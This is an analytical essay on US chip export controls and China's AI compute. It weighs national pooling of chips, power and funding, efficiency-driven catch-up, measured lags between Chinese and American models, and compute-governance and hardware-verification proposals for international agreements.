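Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, reports that in December 2025 China switched on a research network that links 40 cities and is 98% as efficient as a single data centre. Efficiency depends on the size of the model, the number of chips and how often the sites exchange data. Without those details, the 98% figure is no evidence that a frontier training run would work on such a network.

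### Electricity

A national pool would include many Ascend chips, which need about twice as much power as Nvidia's B200 to do the same computation. China can supply the extra power. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares the layers of the AI industry and finds that China leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

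Renewable power in Inner Mongolia costs around 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily, and the climate is cool enough for natural cooling nearly ten months a year. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts. If they ran all year at that price, the bill would be:

170,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $74 million

That is little more than 1% of what the data centre cost. If Nvidia chips would use half as much power, Huawei's inefficiency adds about $37 million a year, or somewhat more with cooling. Even if electricity were several times more expensive, this would be a small part of the cost of a $6.4 billion cluster.

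Cheap power therefore cancels out the running cost of inefficient chips, but that cost was never very large, and the supply of power matters more. A pool of 1.7 million H100e with Horinger's mix of chips would need about 3.6 gigawatts, so a country that can connect new data centres quickly has an advantage in building it. But chips are much scarcer in China than electricity, and American developers can get them. DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode reports that the schedule for the site's first 160,000 chips depends on how many Huawei can make. That order would take half of the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

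### Money

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported in *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* that Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile would mostly run the network, and at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. Adding the power grid would raise the total to at least $735 billion. The plan was at an early stage, and Avcioglu (2026) notes in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* that the government had not confirmed it.

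The plan comes to $59 billion a year. American technology companies intended to spend about 12 times as much on AI in 2026, $725 billion. The comparison is a little unfair to China, because building is cheaper there and the plan leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. But those companies have less to spend than their American competitors. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

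A larger budget might not buy many more chips. At Horinger's cost, $59 billion would pay for about nine similar data centres a year, with 750,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, and private companies want them too. China could borrow more, but if it insists on Chinese chips, the extra money would mostly raise their price until Huawei and its suppliers can increase production.

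### What Beijing has built

China has spent several years connecting its data centres. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, launched a national computing network in 2021. The programme is meant to make better use of scarce chips and move work to western China, where land and electricity are cheaper, according to *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* by MERICS, a Berlin think tank. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres by 2023, and a target of 300 exaflops for 2025.

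CSIS compares that target with 8,840 exaflops for the five American developers and finds a thirtyfold gap, but the two figures aren't measured the same way. CSIS counts each H100 at 4 petaflops, about four times its 16-bit speed, while Hanso gives the Chinese target for 32-bit numbers, which chips process more slowly.

By September 2026 the network had grown to eight hubs and ten clusters, with more than 70 data routes between the main regions. A national platform is connecting the local platforms in 31 provinces and regions. China Daily says its purpose is to pool the nation's computing resources, but it works as a marketplace, with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers. This helps a small company find spare chips, but it doesn't give one developer the use of 170,000 chips for 100 days.

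Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is closer to a national training centre. The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded it in 2018 to pool resources for advanced research. With Huawei, it leads a project called China Computing Net, which links AI data centres and supercomputers and can combine different kinds of chips. Its director, Gao Wen, compares the idea to the electricity grid, where customers don't care which power station supplies them. Huawei used the laboratory's computers to help train early versions of its PanGu language models on Ascend chips, and the laboratory has released a language model of its own. This is MERICS's account from about 2024. It suggests that a state laboratory can organise a training run, but the models were well below the frontier.

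China also has an office that could give the order, the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Communist Party set up in 2023 under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. CSIS notes that Ding also heads the group that directs research money and approves mergers in the chip industry. He has visited Peng Cheng Laboratory.

### Why the owners resist

Some Chinese scientists want the state to go further. Zhang Yunquan, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complained in 2024 that competition among so many developers had scattered computing resources and delayed a national model. He wanted the government to form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme behind China's nuclear weapons and first satellite.

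That programme didn't have to take equipment from profitable companies. If Alibaba gave up its best chips, its own models would fall behind and it might lose cloud customers, while another company or a state laboratory got the finished model. It would also have to let outsiders into its data centres, and perhaps show them its training methods. A company with smuggled chips has another reason not to list them on a government platform, because a leak could expose its supplier.

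Local governments have paid for many of the data centres and want local companies to use them. More than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres by March 2023. Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, has warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction. MERICS thinks rivalry between agencies could lead to fragmented and wasteful investment, as it has in earlier infrastructure programmes. It also doubts that companies will set competition aside to help smaller ones.

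Beijing could overcome this resistance if it cared enough. It stopped companies from buying H200s they badly wanted, so it could presumably also make them lend chips. But a ban is simpler to enforce because customs officers can hold a shipment at the border, while a pooled run needs months of cooperation from the engineers who know each cluster. An unwilling company could offer its worst chips and assign its best engineers to other work.

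### The forecast of centralisation

CSIS nevertheless expects China to centralise, and thinks China can build clusters of 100,000 chips and later perhaps 300,000 to 1 million. It expects China to hide these clusters, for example in aluminium smelters or industrial parks near large dams, where heavy electricity use is normal. The United States might then learn of a major advance one or two years late.

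If that is right, the absence of any known national run is weak evidence that there hasn't been one. Secrecy is more plausible for a run of Grok 4's size, which would use 170,000 H100e out of more than 2 million, than for one that took most of the country's chips. The larger run would almost certainly force companies to delay their models and cut services, which customers and investors would notice.

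CSIS's count of chips makes centralisation look easier than it is. The total for the end of 2025, given in the paper as both 4.6 million and 4.8 million, includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips. At 15% of an H100 each, these are the equivalent of fewer than 300,000 H100s. CSIS also left out smuggled chips, which are among the best for training, so in that respect its total is too low.

The scale China would have to match has also grown. CSIS used xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis as its benchmark. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more doublings from Colossus 2's 1.2 million H100e would bring the record to almost 5 million by late 2027 or early 2028. American companies use only part of a site for one training run, so they can do a very large run and still have chips left for experiments and customers.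 China would have to pool much of its national stock for each run of that size.

So far, Beijing has spread chips among many users. The few H200s it let in went to several internet companies, which received about 10,000 each, and the draft plan for data centres would serve hospitals, factories and city governments as well as AI developers. CSIS itself warns that China could concentrate its resources on the wrong approach. Having several competing developers reduces that risk, and DeepSeek thinks it is only three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

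A milder policy of moving companies' inference to Ascends and H20s would bring some of the same benefit by freeing their faster Nvidia chips for training. Beijing's July 2026 guidance pushes companies in this direction, and DeepSeek's planned cluster is consistent with it. Each developer would keep its own chips and engineers, but none would get a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's.

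## How long the controls can hold, and what that means for compute governance

If China pooled its chips for one training run, it would soon have to pool them again for a bigger one, because frontier runs keep growing. Meanwhile, the compute needed to match the results of an old run keeps falling. How long the controls can last therefore depends on their goal. They can keep a rival some distance behind the leaders for as long as the leaders have many more chips, but they can delay the rival from reaching a fixed level of capability by a few years at most, even without chip smuggling.

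### Three years of growth

Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. If efficiency improves threefold, a developer can reach the same capability with a third of the compute.

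| Years after Grok 4 | Frontier run (FLOP) | Grok 4's capability, if efficiency triples each year (FLOP) | Grok 4's capability, if efficiency improves sixfold each year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

A frontier training run in mid-2028 would need about 21 million H100s running for 100 days at 35% utilisation. The Institute for Progress's forecast implied that all Chinese companies together would have less than half that at the end of 2027, the equivalent of 9 million H100s. Matching Grok 4's capability would take about 6,200 H100s if efficiency tripled each year. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would take about 770, close to the 758 that the US rule of November 2026 lets Chinese companies rent abroad without a licence.

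The fivefold growth may not last. If the largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will have about 10 million H100e in mid-2028, half of what the frontier run would need. Developers would have to train for longer or connect several sites. If American training runs grew more slowly while Chinese ones kept growing, keeping China behind would become harder.

### How fast efficiency improves

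Estimates of efficiency gains differ widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites gains of between a factor of 3 and a factor of 60 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates gains from pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one with less compute. Its estimates range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but there were few suitable pairs and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

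*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks down the gains from better algorithms by cause and estimates a total of about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.3-fold a year. An earlier estimate was 22,000-fold. Most of the gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains also depend on the size of the training run, and for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP they might total only 20-fold over ten years, less than the improvement in hardware.

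If these findings are right, a yearly rate is only a rough average of a few large jumps, and a government can't count on several years passing before the next one. A developer with little compute would also gain less from each jump than one with a lot.

The uncertainty matters a great deal for denying a fixed capability. Suppose that controls hold Chinese developers to runs the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining, about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4's capability comes within their reach after:

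years = log(compute needed at the start ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5.7 |
| 3-fold | Low end in Barnett | 3.6 |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | High end in Barnett | 1.0 |

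Even these times may be too long, because Grok 4 seems to have used far more compute than its capability required. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, scored higher than Grok 4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though the compute figures for both models are speculative. Starting from GPT-5, a Chinese developer would have to wait about 21 months at a threefold gain and 13 months at a sixfold one.

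### What a lead in chips is worth in time

Falling training costs don't necessarily help a follower overtake the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money. If everyone has the new methods, the biggest spender therefore stays ahead and reaches each new capability first.

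A simple model turns this into a lag. It treats growth in compute and in efficiency as interchangeable, and assumes that both sides grow at the same rate and have the same methods. The follower then trails by:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute × yearly efficiency gain)

With compute growing fivefold a year, the lags are:

| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if efficiency improves sixfold each year |
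|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 8 months |
| 25-fold | 14 months | 11 months |
| 100-fold | 20 months | 16 months |

A huge advantage in chips therefore gives the leader a surprisingly short lead in time. To double that lead, the leader has to square its advantage, for example by increasing it from tenfold to a hundredfold.

Controls can still lengthen China's lag by slowing the growth of its training runs. If Chinese training runs only doubled in size each year while American ones grew fivefold, a tenfold American advantage would become 156-fold after three years. With efficiency tripling each year, the lag would grow from 10 months to 22. Huawei's shortage of memory makes slower growth plausible, although Chinese developers can also train on foreign chips.

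Pilz and colleagues discuss several reasons why real lags might be longer or shorter than such a model predicts. Leading developers attract top researchers and have stopped publishing many of their methods, so a follower may get new methods late. But a company that publishes its model's weights gives everyone the result of its training run, and a spy who steals unpublished weights gives that result to one rival.

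Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute hardly improves them and followers catch up. If a dangerous ability has such a ceiling, a permanent lead in general capability won't prevent a rival from acquiring it. The leader gets some time to prepare, perhaps by using its better model to find and fix security flaws. Pilz and colleagues warn that using a better model for defense may work poorly in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model designed.

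### How far Chinese models trail

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months on Epoch AI's index, with an average of seven. Epoch calculates the gap for each day by finding when the leading American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model. It treats scores within a point of each other as equal. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. The data end in December 2025, so they exclude the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

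Later evaluations give similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In another assessment, CAISI found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but behind the US frontier (CAISI, 2026).

| Comparison | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
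| Best Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average | 2023–2025 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (CAISI) | About 8 months | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, reasoning only (DeepSeek) | 3–6 months | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware) | 6–7 months | November 2026 |

The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which forecasts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months because of the new limits on renting and distillation. The forecast is a trade journalist's reading of several reports rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the delays that Tencent and Moonshot expect.

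Other measures show a much smaller gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global (2026). But a percentage depends on where the scale starts, and a small percentage can still mean a real lag. Epoch AI finds the frontier has risen 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, so a seven-month lag is about 8 points, or only 5% of a score of 150.

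The measured gap between Chinese and US models also depends on the type of test. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, where users vote for the answers they prefer (Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026)). But when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3's ability to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, it scored significantly below the latest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). One possible explanation is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A model can learn from another model's text how to write answers that people like, but this may not be enough to learn a long and difficult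 attack.

Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September in the rankings of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, because American developers had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### Why the lag says little about the controls

Chinese companies might trail by seven or eight months because of the controls, or almost entirely for other reasons. The lag alone can't show which, because nobody knows how large it would be without the controls. Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first controls, so it gives no earlier lag for comparison. The gap peaked in May 2024, seven months after the United States banned sales of the A800 and H800, and later narrowed even though Washington added controls on memory that December.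 GPT-4 was an unusually large step that developers had to work out how to copy, so this pattern isn't evidence that stricter rules helped China.

Chinese developers have also made up for missing chips in other ways. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute. In the simple model, a sixteenfold gap in compute gives a lag of 10 to 12 months. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 5 points lower, which is about four months of progress at the frontier, so its lag was about seven months. The lag may have been shorter because Moonshot used better methods, learned from American models through distillation, or benefited from tests that favour its model. The compute estimates could also be wrong.

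In April 2026, DeepSeek V4-Pro was eight months behind the frontier, which puts it at the frontier of August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Its pretraining took about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated compute. If efficiency alone explained that difference, training efficiency would have improved about eighteenfold a year, which is possible but well above most estimates.

The chips used to train these models came partly from leaks in the controls and partly from legal sales. The lag therefore reflects the actual policy, with its gaps and reversals, rather than what well-enforced controls could achieve. It also responds slowly to policy changes, because a developer has to install new chips and finish a training run before the chips affect a model. The effects of the November 2026 rule may not appear in the lag until well into 2027.

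The lag between the countries' best models also doesn't measure how much AI each country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that country can serve about ten times as many users or run about ten times as many AI agents. So the controls could have a large economic or military effect without changing the lag.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

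Tencent's Hunyuan-Large shows that a good model of 2024 didn't need the best chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent trained it on H20s, which it could buy legally at the time, by using a mixture of experts and splitting the model across many chips. Critics say the controls make China better at doing without American chips, and *Whack-a-Chip* concludes that better software defeats limits on hardware. But the paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, when it has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic power. Nor does Tencent's example show that software could close a gap with a competitor that uses similar methods on more and faster chips.

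Chatham House calls DeepSeek's efficient models and Huawei's Mate60 Pro rational responses to the controls. This is plausible, but China's programme to replace foreign chips began before the October 2022 rules. The first national chip fund dates from 2014, even before the supercomputer ban, and SMIC was working on the process for the Mate60 Pro's chip by early 2020. American measures against Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and Huawei in 2019 may have encouraged some of the later work.

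China increased its efforts to build its own chip industry after October 2022, with the Huawei-led programme in 2023 and the third chip fund in 2024. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because chips were becoming more valuable everywhere. Without controls, though, Tencent would have had little reason to consider moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers.

A better test would compare companies that the controls hit with similar ones that they didn't, before and after each rule. This is hard to do well because Washington targets companies for being capable or important to Beijing, and Beijing subsidises those same companies. If a blacklisted company then spends more on research, a statistician can't easily tell whether the blacklist or the subsidy caused the increase. A comparison that includes only surviving companies would also miss failures like Fujian Jinhua's.

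The controls probably increase the share of China's chips that are made at home while reducing its total compute. Without them, Huawei could have its chips made by TSMC and buy Samsung's memory, so its products would be better and it would need SMIC and CXMT less. The loss of compute matters more in the race for frontier models, but the growth of an independent chip industry matters more for compute governance because it gives China a supply that no foreign government can cut off.

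### Rules that work on companies

Most proposals for compute governance rely on a supplier's ability to refuse service. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on oversight. A developer would have to notify its government of large training runs and submit to risk assessments. A developer that refused couldn't get enough chips for a frontier run. An ordinary company would have little choice but to comply, since it can't make its own chips.

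Customer checks work in a similar way. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from data on electricity use, network traffic and chip activity. That result comes from cooperative data centres, and researchers have not systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job among several providers.

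Regulators use compute thresholds to decide which developers to examine. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining took slightly less than that, although CAISI places the model only eight months behind the frontier. Ansari points out that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers to report their own figures.

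Regulators can keep lowering a threshold as efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes an expert panel that would do so whenever a model matched existing performance with less compute. This keeps the rule up to date but makes it cover more and more developers. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁴ after three years.

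Chatham House recommends several layers of control, including compute thresholds, limits on the use of AI models and identity checks for cloud customers. Together, these would be harder to evade than any one of them alone, at least for a foreign company that uses American services. But a Chinese state laboratory training its own model on Ascend chips in a Chinese data centre would face none of them.

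### Agreements with a state that has its own chips

Belfield's international proposal resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency certified their regulation of frontier AI. Most countries would have good reason to join because they have no other source of these chips. China has a partial source in Huawei, so the offer is worth less to Beijing each year that Huawei's output grows. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would also be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train well across scattered sites.

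A state with its own supply of chips has to be persuaded to limit itself, and it will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores one way to provide it. Each AI chip would have a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case, that checks what the chip is doing. China and the United States would probably not trust a processor designed by the other. They could develop an open design together, or each could supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors got different results.

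Inspectors would also have to make sure that factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one in every 1,000 in detail. If a government slipped in a batch of 1,000 altered devices, the chance that inspectors would examine at least one is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Sampling is a much better safeguard against secret training than against model theft. It would almost certainly detect a batch of 10,000 altered devices, enough for a sizeable training cluster. But a single altered device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and sampling would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it.

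Older chips are also a problem because they have no such processor. A training run of Grok 4's size needs 170,000 H100e for 100 days, so China could declare 92% of the 2.2 million in its official count and still have enough undeclared chips for one. Smuggled chips would be the easiest to leave out, since they have no proper sales records. As efficiency improves, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller hidden clusters.

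Under Barnett's plan for an agreement, governments would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient. They would also ban training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. Inspectors might check the limits on research by interviewing researchers, since relatively few people can advance the frontier. A classified laboratory that a state refuses to open would be harder to check, and interviews would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

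The monitoring technology is also far from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure their own use, and another four years for those chips to become widespread enough. If work began in January 2027, the chips would not be widespread enough until mid-2032 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2035. China may have its own EUV machines by then. A device in Nvidia's chips also wouldn't monitor Huawei's Ascend chips unless Huawei built one in too.

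### Whether controls help or hinder an agreement

Supporters argue that the controls give democracies more time. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China. A larger lead would let American developers spend longer on safety, or let their government negotiate without fearing that China would overtake them.

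The simple model gives a rough estimate of the time gained. Suppose the United States has ten times China's compute and stops advancing, while China's training runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency triples each year. China would catch up in about 10 months, or about 15 if controls held the growth of its runs to twofold a year. The extra five months could be useful for testing a dangerous model, but developing and spreading the monitoring technology would take much longer.

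In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that Washington would ever use its lead to slow down. She asked supporters of stricter controls in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and none had a clear answer. Evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet many Americans still talk as if China were about to win. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Her evidence is partly anecdotal, but she identifies a real gap in the argument for using controls to gain time, which depends on the lead being large enough at some point to slow down.

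The controls could also give Washington something to offer. In 2025 Beijing asked for access to high-bandwidth memory, so an agreement might trade memory for inspections. This offer works only if Washington keeps the restrictions until China accepts the conditions and then reliably lifts them. Washington's reversals on the H20 and H200 give Beijing little reason to trust such a promise.

The controls also make China harder to inspect. They encourage its companies to buy chips without records, and its government to build a separate supply chain and perhaps to hide its largest clusters. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, recommends renting out chips through large data centres, where they are easier to track. The November 2026 rule instead pushes Chinese companies out of foreign data centres whose operators depend on American suppliers and towards Chinese ones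 that Washington can't inspect.

Controls on chipmaking equipment fit Barnett's plan better. He wants production to stay in a few factories so that inspectors can count new chips as they are made. These controls also encourage China to develop its own machines, but that is slow, and meanwhile the controls limit how many advanced chips China can make.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classifies each by how easily they could reverse it. He considers a refusal to allow inspections reversible, since the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. The spread of untracked chips would be difficult to reverse, and progress in algorithms or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few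 to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

He advises governments to act early because they may not notice when it becomes too late. This is sensible advice for cheap measures, such as registering chips and sharing information about large data centres. The case is weaker for expensive measures, because governments that don't know when it will be too late also can't tell how much time each measure would gain them.
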